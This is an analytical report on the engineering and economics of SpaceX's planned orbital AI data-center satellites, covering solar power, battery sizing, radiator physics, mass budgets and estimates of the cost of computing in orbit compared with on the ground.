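The two main targets don't fit together well. At 830,000 satellites a year, SpaceX would fill its one million places in about 14 months. If satellites last five years, launching 100 gigawatts a year would eventually keep 500 gigawatts in orbit, and a million satellites would have to average 500 kW each to supply that. Even keeping a million satellites of today's design running would take 200,000 replacements a year. SpaceX expects its satellites to grow, and it mentions "potentially millions" of them in one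 passage of the prospectus.

SpaceX also told investors that it could succeed at well below its long-term goal, and that it believes 10 gigawatts a year would make a commercially attractive business. This smaller target is more useful for judging the plan, but it would still require about 1,000 Starship flights a year, carrying almost 40 times the mass that the whole world launched in 2025. Launching 10 gigawatts a year from 2028 would put 30 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030, less than the 49 gigawatts SpaceX says were available in the US in 2025. Musk's forecast that AI will be mainly in space by then therefore requires a launch rate much closer to the larger target.

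### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX first filed the prospectus confidentially, then made it public on May 20. The company expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. The satellites would initially do energy-intensive work such as inference and connect to users through Starlink.

The 2028 date was consistent with Musk's public statements. At Davos in January he had called space-based AI a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. His 36-month forecast from February ran to early 2029. If both the filing and the forecast held, space would become the cheapest place for AI little more than a year after the first satellite. Starlink took much longer than that to become profitable after its first launches.

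The risk factors got more attention. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April that SpaceX had warned of "unproven technologies" in the confidential version. US law requires such warnings, and they protect a company if shareholders later sue, so they are weak evidence of how likely SpaceX thinks failure is. Ehsan also quoted a phrase about "technologies that do not exist", which in the prospectus covers a list of projects including a lunar economy and human augmentation as well as computing in orbit. Elsewhere in the document, SpaceX wrote that its 100-gigawatt goal needs no fundamental technological advance.

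Like Starcloud, SpaceX does not expect to repair processors in space. It expects the satellites to wear out before the computers inside them do, which would cut short the working life of expensive chips. It also warns that a breakthrough in energy on Earth, such as cheaper nuclear power, could remove much of the reason for going to orbit.

SpaceX claims in its risk factors that nobody has "operated or attempted to operate orbital AI compute", which is wrong as written. Starcloud-1, which SpaceX had launched, did so the previous December, and the prospectus cites an article by Starcloud's chief executive. SpaceX may have meant computing on a commercial scale, in which case the claim is fair.

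### Nvidia's Space-1 module

On March 16, Nvidia separately announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, which combines a CPU and a Rubin GPU for spacecraft with little room, power or weight to spare. It is designed to let satellites run large AI models on the data they collect. Nvidia did not give the module's price, weight or power draw, and said only that it would be available "at a later date".

Nvidia advertised up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100 for inference in space. It did not explain the figure, but a Rubin GPU peaks at 50 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic, about 25 times the H100's peak of about 2 petaflops in eight-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros. If that is the basis, much of the gain comes from using shorter numbers, because a Rubin GPU is only about four times as fast as an H100 when both use 16-bit arithmetic.

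The announcement named six companies that were using Nvidia hardware for space missions: Starcloud, Aetherflux (solar power in space), Axiom Space (space station construction), Kepler Communications (data relay between satellites), Planet Labs (Earth photography) and Sophia Space (computing platforms for orbit). Only Aetherflux's chief executive mentioned Space-1 by name, and the six were not listed as its customers. Kepler and Sophia described using Jetson Orin, a small low-power computer that Nvidia already sold.

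Nvidia's reasons for going to space differed from Musk's. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that "intelligence must live wherever data is generated", which is a reason to put a modest computer on an imaging satellite even if electricity on Earth is cheap and plentiful. SpaceX, which was not among the six partners, wanted to move work from data centers on the ground into orbit. That spring it was also planning to design its own chips for this through Terafab, though it expected to keep buying many of its processors from other companies.

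## June 2026: powering and cooling the AI1 satellite

SpaceX showed the AI1 satellite in a video on X on June 8, a few days before its shares began trading. Musk presented it with Ian Dahl, the company's director of satellite engineering. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) noted in July that the scope of the individual satellites had been largely unknown before the video. Most of the spacecraft is solar panel and radiator, with a fairly small box in the middle for the computer.

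The main figures match SpaceX's Starmind page: 20 m tall when deployed, 70 m from wingtip to wingtip, and 120 kW of computing on average, with peaks of 150 kW. The assumptions behind them come from the video transcript *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), according to which SpaceX expects each square meter of solar panel to produce 250 watts and each square meter of radiator to shed about 1,400 watts. Quartz (2026) reported a 150 kW solar array and a liquid radiator with redundant pumping loops and micrometeoroid shielding. *SpaceX AI Constellation* (ORAC, 2026), an aviation forum post with a copied list of specifications, gives the radiator's area as 110 square meters.

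These numbers are consistent with one another. At 250 watts per square meter, a 150 kW array covers 600 square meters. At 1,400 watts per square meter, a 110-square-meter radiator handles 154 kW, just above the peak.

SpaceX also plans to give AI1 laser links carrying about a terabit per second, either to other AI1 satellites or to Starlink, which would pass the results to the ground. Musk called AI1 much simpler than a Starlink satellite because it doesn't need the large, complex antennas. That is fair for communications, but AI1 would also have to remove 120 kW of heat from a single computer, which no Starlink satellite has to do.

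### Changes since June

SpaceX called the June design a "draft version", and the power figures soon rose. Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026) reported that Musk had raised them on July 16 so that the satellite could carry a full Rubin NVL72. Basenor is a Tesla accessories seller that also runs a news page, but later reports also gave higher figures. In August, Ehsan gave an average of 175 kW. In October, Jin's *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that Musk now promised more than 250 kW of solar panels per satellite.

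| | June 8 | July 16, from Basenor | October 2, from Jin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 150 kW | no figure | more than 250 kW |
| Average power | 120 kW | about 160 kW | about 160–210 kW |
| Peak power | 150 kW | about 250 kW, with batteries | about 250 kW, with batteries |
| Wingspan | 70 m | 70 m | more than 75 m |
| Radiator | 110 m² | 110 m² | no figure |

Jin attributed the average and peak in the last column to earlier statements by SpaceX and Musk. SpaceX's published figure of 210 kW for the array falls between the June and October values. In late August, Tom's Hardware was still giving the June power figures. SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) has the newer power figure in its headline but seems to describe AI1 and SpaceX's next communications satellite as one spacecraft, so the throughput of 10 terabits per second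 may not apply to AI1.

The October wingspan is only slightly longer than the June one, but the array produces at least two-thirds more power, so the panels must have become wider or more efficient. At 250 watts per square meter, generating 250 kW would take 1,000 square meters of panels, with an average width of about 13 m along the whole span.

### From sunlight to electricity

In orbit, each square meter receives 1,361 watts of sunlight. Solar cells with an efficiency of 22% turn 299 of those watts into electricity, so 120 kW requires about 400 square meters of cells, a little less than the area of a basketball court.

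A working satellite needs more than 400 square meters of panels because gaps and frames take up some of the area, cables and converters turn some of the electricity into heat, and radiation gradually damages the cells. If each of these reduces the power by 10%, the satellite needs about 550 square meters, close to the 600 in SpaceX's design.

SpaceX's 250 watts per square meter is about 18% of the sunlight reaching the panels, which suggests ordinary silicon cells. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates almost the same output, 239 watts per square meter, for the panels of Starlink V3, SpaceX's newest communications satellite. The latest panels on the International Space Station produce 407 watts per square meter from gallium arsenide cells, which cost several times as much per watt as silicon.

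Most of the absorbed sunlight becomes heat, which makes the cells less efficient. Gaalema and colleagues show the efficiency of thin silicon cells falling from about 20% at 25 °C to 15.5% at 85 °C. The panels are large and thin enough to radiate this heat from the front and back. They settle at roughly 30 to 50 °C, and none of their heat has to pass through the computer's cooling system.

Losses and aging may also explain the gap between the 150 kW array and the 120 kW average. If the panels lose 2% of their output each year, a 150 kW array produces about 136 kW after five years. If 10% of that is lost on the way to the chips, about 122 kW reaches them. A computing peak of 150 kW must then draw partly on a battery, since even a new array would lose some of its power on the way to the chips.

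Dahl said the panels would use technology from Starlink V3, some of which has now flown. Kennedy (2026) notes in *Is Starmind Realistic?* that Starship put 26 V3 satellites into orbit on September 28. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a V3 produces about 60 kW, so the June version of AI1 would need two and a half times as much panel area.

### The orbit and the battery

The size of the battery depends mostly on how long the satellite spends in the Earth's shadow. At 600 km, the lower end of the range SpaceX gave, one orbit takes about 96 minutes. On an ordinary path, the satellite can be in shadow for up to 35 of those minutes. Running 120 kW of chips through the longest shadow period takes about 71 kWh.

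The battery would have to hold much more than 71 kWh. It would go through some 27,000 nights in five years, and lithium cells last that many cycles only if each cycle uses only part of their capacity. If each cycle used 40%, the satellite would need about 177 kWh of batteries, which would weigh more than a ton at 150 watt-hours per kilogram. The solar array would also have to be about 1.6 times as large to recharge the battery while running the computer.

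A dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km removes most of this burden, but not all of it. The orbit's plane doesn't always face the Sun squarely, because the Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4° and a sun-synchronous orbit at this height misses the poles by about 8°. Around one solstice the two angles add up, and the satellite passes through the edge of the Earth's shadow on every orbit, although Gaalema and colleagues describe the orbit as free of eclipses all year. The geometry gives an eclipse season of about three months, with up to 20 minutes of darkness per orbit. At 800 km, the upper end of SpaceX's range, the season lasts about ten weeks and the longest eclipse about 17 minutes. The eclipses disappear only at about 1,400 km.

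SpaceX can either run the chips on a battery during these short nights or pause them. A battery of about 70 kWh, weighing perhaps half a ton, would supply 120 kW through the longest night if it could discharge 60% of its capacity each time. Pausing the chips would lose about 4% of the year's computing, but it looks like the better choice for work that can wait, since half a ton is a lot on a satellite this light. The battery for the 250 kW peaks can be much smaller, because adding 50 kW for one minute takes less than 1 kWh.

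### Getting the power to the chips and the heat away

The panels produce direct current, so the satellite can skip the first step in a ground data center, converting the grid's alternating current to direct current. It still has to carry about 150 kW along wings more than 30 m long. That takes 1,500 amperes at 100 volts, but only 375 amperes at 400 volts. Cable losses grow with the square of the current, so the same cable wastes a sixteenth as much power at the higher voltage. But high voltages can cause arcs in the thin, electrically charged gas at these altitudes. The space station's arrays run at about 160 volts.

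The last conversion has to happen right beside the chip. Gaalema and colleagues list a power limit of 1,800 watts at 0.82 volts for the Rubin GPU, which works out to about 2,200 amperes. At that limit, 72 GPUs draw 130 kW, which is more than the June average and helps explain the July increase.

Heat passes from the chips into metal plates with coolant flowing through them. If the coolant is water and warms by 10 °C, removing 120 kW of heat requires a flow of 2.9 kg per second. Water freezes at 0 °C, so it could freeze in the radiator, which keeps losing heat when the computer is idle. The International Space Station uses ammonia in its outside loops because it stays liquid down to −78 °C.

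The pumps use about 1.2 kW, or 1% of the computer's power, if they raise the pressure by two atmospheres and are 50% efficient. SpaceX claims that its satellites will cut the power used for cooling by a factor of ten. That is plausible compared with a data center that uses chillers, but the reduction would be smaller compared with a Vera Rubin site cooled by outside air.

Musk said in the video that cooling is much easier in space than on Earth. But Ariel Ekblaw, a co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, said at a conference that month that it was really hard to get the heat off servers in orbit, which she compared to "little volcanoes", as quoted in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). The vacuum around a satellite is an excellent insulator, as it is in a thermos flask, so the difficulty of cooling depends on how large and hot the radiator can be.

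### How large the radiator has to be

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

power = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface emits compared with a perfect emitter, on a scale from 0 to 1. White radiator paint reaches about 0.9. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the emitting area in square meters, and T is the surface temperature in kelvins (0 °C is 273 K). A flat panel emits from both faces, so each square meter of panel adds two square meters to A.

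At 320 K (47 °C), each face of the panel emits 535 watts per square meter, or 1,070 for both faces, so radiating 120 kW takes 112 square meters of panel. At 350 K (77 °C), the two faces together emit about 1,530 watts per square meter, and 78 square meters are enough. Raising the absolute temperature by 9% cuts the area by 30% because emission rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature.

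The radiator also absorbs heat, so SpaceX plans to keep it edge-on to the Sun. Even with a white coating that absorbs only 20% of sunlight, the panel would take in about 270 watts per square meter if it faced the Sun, compared with about 24 if it were five degrees off edge-on.

Infrared light from the Earth is harder to avoid. The Earth emits about 240 watts per square meter on average, and from 600 km it fills about a quarter of each face's effective view, even when the panel is edge-on to the ground. With an emissivity of 0.9, the two faces together absorb about 108 watts per square meter. (Gaalema and colleagues use a lower figure, equivalent to about 70.) Adding the stray sunlight to the 108 watts gives about 130 watts per square meter to subtract.

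| Panel temperature | Emitted per m² of panel | Left after absorbed heat | Panel needed for 120 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 K (47 °C) | 1,070 W | 940 W | 128 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 W | 1,400 W | 86 m² |

This leaves out sunlight reflected from the Earth, which is weak along the line between day and night, and heat from the satellite's own warm solar panels. The radiator would need to be somewhat larger to handle both.

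SpaceX's figure of 1,400 watts per square meter is therefore physically reasonable, but it requires a hot radiator. The panel would have to be at about 77 °C if the figure subtracts absorbed heat, or about 69 °C if it doesn't. Even a perfect emitter that absorbed no heat would have to be at 60 °C. At the June design's average load of 120 kW, the 110-square-meter radiator could run at about 58 °C.

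The same radiator is too small to handle the later power figures continuously. Shedding a constant 250 kW would heat its 110-square-meter panel to almost 120 °C, hotter than the chips can be. At 1,400 watts per square meter, that load would need about 180 square meters. Either the 250 kW peaks are very short, or SpaceX has enlarged the radiator and the published lists don't show it.

### How hot the coolant can be

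Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chips have to be hotter than the coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. Gaalema and colleagues give Nvidia's limit for the inside of the chip as 105 °C. They estimate that a Rubin GPU runs at 85 to 90 °C with coolant at 45 °C. With coolant at 60 °C, the GPU almost reaches the limit, and with hotter coolant it has to slow down.

A hot chip is also less efficient, because more current leaks through its transistors when they should be off and it needs a higher voltage to stay stable. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated the chip figures in the table from Rubin's published operating point at 45 °C, and they caution that the other values need experimental confirmation. The radiator areas follow from the formula, assuming that the panel is as hot as the coolant and absorbs 130 watts per square meter.

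| Coolant | Clock speed | Energy per token | Radiator for 120 kW | Radiator for equal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J | 131 m² | 131 m² |
| 60 °C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 107 m² | 137 m² |
| 85 °C | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J | 78 m² | 117 m² |

If these estimates are right, hotter coolant helps much less than the fourth-power law suggests. Raising the coolant from 45 °C to 60 °C shrinks the radiator by almost a fifth at constant power, but the chips then need 29% more energy per token. To produce as much text as before, the satellite would need 154 kW, a larger solar array and a slightly larger radiator than at 45 °C. At 85 °C the radiator would be smaller, but the array would have to grow by half and the operator would need more GPUs to make up for the slower clock.

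SpaceX could do somewhat better. The coolant heats up as it passes the chips, so the radiator can be a few degrees warmer on average than the coolant at the inlet. Better contact between chip and coolant would help more. Gaalema and colleagues speculate that an improved system could run an 80 °C radiator with chips at 105 °C, but it would probably be more complex and heavier. Without such an improvement, SpaceX's 1,400 watts per square meter looks too optimistic for Rubin chips at full speed, though the June radiator could probably handle the average load.

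### Comparison with the International Space Station

The International Space Station has the largest power and cooling system ever run in orbit. In his October post, Musk put the output of AI1's array about 20% above the station's, which implies a little over 200 kW for the station. The station's average supply is lower, about 84 to 120 kW, because it spends about a third of most orbits in shadow and has to recharge its batteries. The June version of AI1 would therefore give one rack of chips as much power, on average, as the station has for everything on board.

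The station's eight original solar wings cover about 2,500 square meters, much more than AI1's 600. Their cells are decades old and convert only about 14% of sunlight into electricity.

The radiators differ even more. The station's two main ammonia loops can shed 70 kW through six radiators with a combined area of more than 400 square meters, or less than 175 watts per square meter of panel. SpaceX expects at least eight times as much per square meter. Most of the difference comes from temperature. The station's ammonia is a few degrees above 0 °C because it has to cool a cabin where people live and equipment built for room temperature. A panel at 275 K emits 38% as much heat as one at 350 K, and absorbed heat cancels a larger share of what it emits. The station therefore doesn't show that SpaceX's figure is impossible, nor is it evidence that a large pumped radiator will work at 70 °C.

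The station also has astronauts, who have gone outside to replace a leaking ammonia pump. AI1 has no crew, so a micrometeoroid that pierces a tube could drain the loop permanently. Redundant loops protect against this only if the remaining loop can carry enough heat. If each of two loops is sized for half the load, one leak would halve the satellite's computing capacity.

### Mass and manufacturing

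A 120 kW satellite needs about 400 square meters of 22% efficient solar cells and, at the temperatures in the first table, 86 to 128 square meters of two-sided radiator. Physics sets these areas, and better manufacturing can't make a 50 °C radiator panel emit 1,400 watts per square meter. But the areas are not extreme. Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026) quotes the engineer Andrew McCalip, who told Ars Technica in March that computing in orbit was "not physically impossible" and that the question was whether scaling it up made economic sense. He thought the answer was close.

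The weight of each square meter of radiator and solar array depends on engineering, and SpaceX has left little room for extra mass. At 70 kW per ton, AI1 weighs 1.7 tons if SpaceX's figure uses average power, or 2.1 tons if it uses peak power. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* puts radiators from the station's era at about 13 watts per kilogram and estimates that light carbon-fiber panels with selective coatings could reach 170 to 360. For solar arrays, Gaalema and colleagues give about 62 watts per kilogram for the station's newest panels and project 506 for thin future cells mounted on another structure.

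| Part, for 150 kW | With existing hardware | With projected light hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 2.4 tons | 0.3 tons |
| Radiator | 11.5 tons | 0.4–0.9 tons |
| Computer | 1.8 tons (ground rack) | about 0.5 tons |
| Total | about 16 tons | 1.2–1.7 tons |

With existing hardware, the radiator alone would weigh at least five times as much as SpaceX allows for the whole satellite. With the projected hardware, the parts fit within that limit, but they leave at most 0.9 tons for the structure, batteries, thrusters, laser links, and shielding. The 0.3-ton estimate for the array is also optimistic, since it doesn't include a frame. Comparing existing and projected hardware is a little unfair to AI1, because much of the improvement in the radiator comes from running it hotter, which SpaceX can do without a new material.

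Forethought concludes that cooling is an easier problem than people commonly assume, but adds that nobody has deployed radiators this light at the scale an orbital data center needs. Its estimate is for passive panels, while AI1 pumps liquid through its radiator, which adds the weight of pumps, tubes and coolant.

The solar array may be the more surprising problem. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Starlink V3's array produces 50 watts per kilogram. If that is right, 150 kW of the same panels would weigh 3 tons, so SpaceX couldn't reach its target just by enlarging the V3 array, the approach Dahl described. The estimate is rough, and SpaceX knows the real weight. A heavier AI1 could still fly on Starship, but each launch would carry fewer satellites and the cost per kilowatt would be higher.

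SpaceX also has to make all this in quantity. It is building a solar factory in Bastrop, Texas, and plans a Gigasat Factory there to make thousands of AI satellites, starting as soon as late 2027. The 8,300 satellites needed for one gigawatt would have about five square kilometers of solar panel and nearly one square kilometer of radiator. The solar industry is already large, but the panels it makes for the ground are too heavy for a satellite. Nobody makes deployable liquid radiators by the square kilometer. The radiators have to fold up for launch, open without leaking and hold pressure for years without maintenance.

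### Spreading the chips across the panels

Gaalema and colleagues propose a satellite without a separate radiator. It would have a small computer on the back of every solar panel, so neither electricity nor heat would have to travel more than about a meter. In AI1, power travels inward from the wings to one hot box, and a liquid carries the heat out.

Each panel is a square 1.7 m on a side and supplies 1 kW. The front carries the solar cells, and the back is a vapor chamber, a sealed flat container with a little water inside. The water evaporates where the chip heats it, condenses on the cooler parts of the panel, and seeps back through a wick, so the chamber spreads the heat without a pump. Because the heat leaves through the whole back of the panel, the radiator can be much cooler, at about 35 °C, with the chips at about 40 °C. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Rubin-type chip would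 run 9% faster and use 4% less energy per token than it does with 45 °C coolant.

The proposed design puts about 16,000 of these panels in a strip 20 m wide and 2.2 km long, rolled around a drum for a single Starship launch. It would weigh about 150 tons and provide 16 MW, or 112 kW per ton compared with AI1's 70. A failed panel would disable one chip in 16,000. A puncture would disable one vapor chamber, while a puncture in AI1 could threaten the cooling for all 72 GPUs.

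The weight estimate depends on parts that don't exist yet, including very thin cells that combine silicon with a newer material, perovskite, and have not yet been shown to last in orbit. The 2.2 km flexible strip would be more than 100 times as long as the station's roll-out arrays, which are less than 20 m long. The chips would also have little protection from radiation, with 3 mm of polyethylene on one side and 3 mm of silicon carbide on the other. The polyethylene has about a tenth of the mass per square meter of the 10 mm aluminum shield that Google assumed, and the silicon carbide has about a quarter.

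Gaalema and colleagues describe two intermediate designs. Sophia Space plans to build arrays of up to 2,500 flat tiles, each with its own solar cells, chips and passive cooling. A University of Pennsylvania proposal would hang computers along a tether tens of kilometers long, which Earth's gravity would keep upright.

Spreading the chips out slows the connections between them. Gaalema and colleagues plan on 100 gigabytes per second between neighboring panels, about a thirtieth of a Rubin GPU's data rate inside an NVL72. They compensate by dividing a language model into stages and passing the work from panel to panel. In their example, 512 panels serve 256 users at once, at 553 tokens per second each. That could work well for inference on purpose-built chips, but it wouldn't work for the rack SpaceX has chosen, because its 72 GPUs have to sit close together and their heat therefore has to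 be removed from one place.

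## April to July 2026: what computing in orbit would cost

Between April and July 2026, researchers and consultants published several estimates of the full cost of computing in orbit. Their figures for today's technology range from about 1.5 to more than four times the cost on the ground. Most expect the gap to shrink during the 2030s, but they disagree about whether it will close.

### The items on the bill

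The computer costs about the same on the ground as in orbit. On the ground, the operator also pays for land, a building, electrical and cooling equipment, electricity and technicians. In orbit, the operator pays for a satellite, a launch, a control team and perhaps insurance, and has to replace everything after about five years, when the satellite wears out. A building lasts 15 or 20 years and can house several generations of chips.

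Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) published the most detailed breakdown, *To Boldly Go*, for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They priced a cluster of 16 B300 GPUs that draws 30.5 kW in total. The B300 is the chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks. The table gives their costs per GPU per hour for deployment in 2026.

| Item | In orbit | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, network and storage | $2.00 | $1.81 |
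| Satellite and launch, or building with its power and cooling equipment | $6.29 | $0.36 |
| Operations, including electricity on the ground | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Total | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Total after allowing for failures | $10.91 | $2.49 |

The servers cost about $32,000 per kW in both places. They look more expensive in orbit because Nishball and colleagues assume that investors would want a 15% annual return on such a risky project, compared with 10.3% on the ground. The satellite and its launch add about $100,000 per kW, split almost evenly between the two, while the ground facility costs $12,500. New Space Economy quotes a similar average from the property consultancy JLL, $11,300 per kW for building a data center, excluding land. The last row is based on the assumption that an orbital operator launches 20% more GPUs than it needs and loses 5% of its computing time to radiation.

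### Launch cost per kilowatt

The cost of launch follows from two numbers:

launch cost per kW = satellite mass per kW × launch price per kg

Kilowatts here measure the power delivered to the computer. SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton for AI1 equals 14.3 kg per kW. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates a much heavier satellite, at 34 to 59 kg per kW. He calculated that one megawatt of computing needs 5,640 square meters of solar panel and 2,500 square meters of radiator, which together weigh 29.4 kg per kW. The structure, thrusters, communications, shielding and computer housing make up the rest. He uses 40 kg per kW for most of his cost estimates.

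His solar panels alone, at 16.9 kg per kW, weigh more than SpaceX allows per kW for the whole satellite. He assumes that the panels produce 100 watts per kilogram and lose 15% of their output by the end of the mission, and that the spacecraft itself uses a quarter as much power as the computer. His radiator sheds about 500 watts per square meter and SpaceX's sheds 1,400, partly because SpaceX counts both faces of the panel. SpaceX's mass figure is a design target for a satellite that has not flown, so the real mass may well be between the two estimates.

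Figures for the present launch price also vary widely. SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for up to 22,000 kg, or $3,360 per kg if the customer fills the rocket. Forethought, a research group, uses about $1,500 per kg, and the consultancy Bain & Company uses about $600. Some of this spread probably comes from confusing SpaceX's prices with its costs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75%, which would put its cost at about $840 per kg.

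| Satellite mass per kW | $3,360 per kg | $1,500 per kg | $1,000 per kg | $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 kg (SpaceX's figure for AI1) | $48,000 | $21,000 | $14,300 | $2,900 |
| 20.5 kg (Google's estimate for a Starlink V2 Mini) | $69,000 | $31,000 | $20,500 | $4,100 |
| 40 kg (Turyshev) | $134,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |

For comparison, servers on the ground cost $25,600 per kW in Forethought's model and about $32,000 per kW in Nishball and colleagues' model. Five years of electricity on the ground costs about $4,100 per kW, using Nishball and colleagues' assumptions of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 80% use, and 35% extra for cooling and other overheads.

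At the Falcon 9 list price, launching AI1 would therefore cost at least one and a half times as much as its servers and about 12 times as much as the electricity it saves. At $1,000 per kg, the launch would cost about half as much as the servers but more than three times as much as the electricity. At $200 per kg, it would cost less than the electricity, but launching a satellite of the weight Turyshev gives would still cost twice as much as the electricity saved. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives a lower launch cost of $2,000 per kW by combining $200 per kg with Musk's earlier figure of 100 kW per ton.

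### Where the $200 threshold comes from

Google's often-quoted threshold of $200 per kg is based on the same comparison between launch and electricity costs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a Starlink V2 Mini, which weighs 575 kg and produces an estimated 28 kW, and spread its launch cost over five years. At $200 per kg, the launch costs about $810 per kW per year. US data centers spend between $570 and $3,000 per kW per year on electricity, depending mostly on local prices.

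The threshold leaves out the cost of building the satellite. It is also based on a communications satellite, which carries no rack of GPUs and no radiator large enough to cool one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say they did not attempt a full economic analysis, and that launch might stop being the main obstacle at $200. Some later accounts make the much stronger claim that computing in orbit becomes as cheap as on the ground at that price.

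They expect launch prices to reach that level around 2035. They assume that the price per kilogram falls by about 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. Falcon Heavy's price was $1,800 per kg when that total was about 400 tons. To reach the lower price, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tons, which is about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each, or 180 a year for ten years.

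Prices since Falcon Heavy don't fit this curve well. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons by early 2026, which should have brought the price down to about $700 per kg, but Falcon 9's list price was still $3,360 per kg. SpaceX may have kept the savings as profit because it had little competition. If so, its own costs, which determine what it spends to launch its own satellites, followed the curve more closely than its prices did.

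Forethought estimated Starship's launch cost from the number of times each stage can fly, assuming a complete rocket costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX threw the whole rocket away after each flight, launch would cost about $475 per kg. Flying the booster ten times would reduce this to $228, flying both stages ten times would reduce it to $93, and flying both 25 times would reduce it to about $51. Falcon 9 boosters typically fly about 15 times, so ten flights seems a reasonable goal for Starship's booster. The upper stage is harder to reuse because it has to survive a return from orbit, and SpaceX had not yet reused one.

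### A test that includes the satellite

Turyshev's main result adds the cost of building the satellite. He argues that orbit can compete for ordinary computing work only if:

(launch + build cost per kg) × mass per kW + communications + operations ≤ cost of ground facilities per kW

He puts ground facilities at $10,000 to $40,000 per kW, excluding chips. At 40 kg per kW, an operator could spend $250 to $1,000 per kg on launch and construction together without exceeding the ground cost. Launch alone, at the Falcon 9 list price, is 3.4 to 13.5 times that allowance. Every $1,000 per kW spent on ground links, insurance and other operations lowers the allowance by $25 per kg.

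The test favors orbit by comparing a satellite that lasts about five years with buildings that last 15 or more. It also leaves out the ground operator's electricity bill, which makes orbit look worse. If the ground facility costs $20,000 per kW and lasts 15 years, five years' use costs about $6,700 per kW, ignoring interest, and electricity brings this to $10,800. The allowance at 40 kg per kW would then be $270 per kg, roughly half of Turyshev's $500. For a satellite as light per kW as AI1, it would be about $755 per kg.

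That target is still demanding. The satellite in Nishball and colleagues' breakdown costs about $1.5 million to build and, judging by its launch cost, weighs about a ton, which works out to about $1,500 per kg. At that rate, AI1 would cost more than $21,000 per kW to build, about twice the $10,800 it has to beat, before launch costs.

Satellites that fail early raise the cost further. Turyshev calculates that if 10% of the surviving satellites fail each year, computing over a five-year mission costs 27% more per unit delivered. At 20% a year, it costs 58% more. The chips in orbit also lose value as newer, more efficient ones come out. If they lose 20% a year, on top of 10% failures, the added cost rises from 27% to 93%. But a ground operator who keeps the same chips for five years suffers the same loss of value, so most of that rise shouldn't count against orbit. Ground operators, however,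 can replace the chips early and keep the building.

### Forethought's six scenarios

Forethought compared six scenarios for running one gigawatt of computing, three on the ground and three in orbit. Each includes $25.6 billion for the computing hardware.

| Scenario | Five-year cost | Cost without the computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
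| Ground, own solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, own solar with batteries only | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

On these figures, computing in orbit would cost about the same as on the ground once launch costs fell to around $100 per kg. Forethought thinks this could happen within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track, though it doesn't expect orbit to provide a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030.

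The cheaper orbital scenarios also assume better hardware. Servers are 17% lighter than ground servers in the $100 case and 54% lighter in the $50 case, and the radiators are lighter and run hotter. Forethought's slow deployment forecast implies about 41 kg per kW. At that weight, plus the 38% that Forethought adds for failed chips, cutting the launch price from $250 to $100 per kg saves about $8.5 billion. The table shows a saving of $13.2 billion, so more than a third of it must come from better hardware. If SpaceX reached $100 per kg with heavy satellites, computing in orbit would still cost more than computing on the ground.

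The 38% increase comes from assuming that 9% of the chips in orbit fail permanently each year. Forethought applies it only to launch and the parts of the satellite other than the chips, because an operator on the ground would also have to buy replacement chips. The increase looks somewhat pessimistic. Nishball and colleagues report that 3–6% of GPUs on the ground need human attention each year, and a satellite whose chips fail one at a time still has about 80% of its computing power on average over five years. But nobody has measured the failure rate of a large GPU cluster in orbit.

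### Why the estimates differ

The three estimates of today's premium rank in the same order as their launch costs. The masses in the table are derived from each estimate's launch figures.

| Estimate | Launch price per kg | Implied mass per kW | Launch cost per kW | Cost relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company | $600 | 23 kg | $14,000 | 1.5 times |
| BCG | $1,500 | 20 kg | $30,000 | 2.5–3 times |
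| Nishball and colleagues | $1,400–1,800 | 29–37 kg | $52,000 | 3.6 times, or 4.4 after failures |

Bain also writes that launching a 100-megawatt system at $600 per kg would cost more than the computing hardware. This is inconsistent with its own figures, at least for launch alone, because launch would cost $14,000 per kW, about half the cost of the servers.

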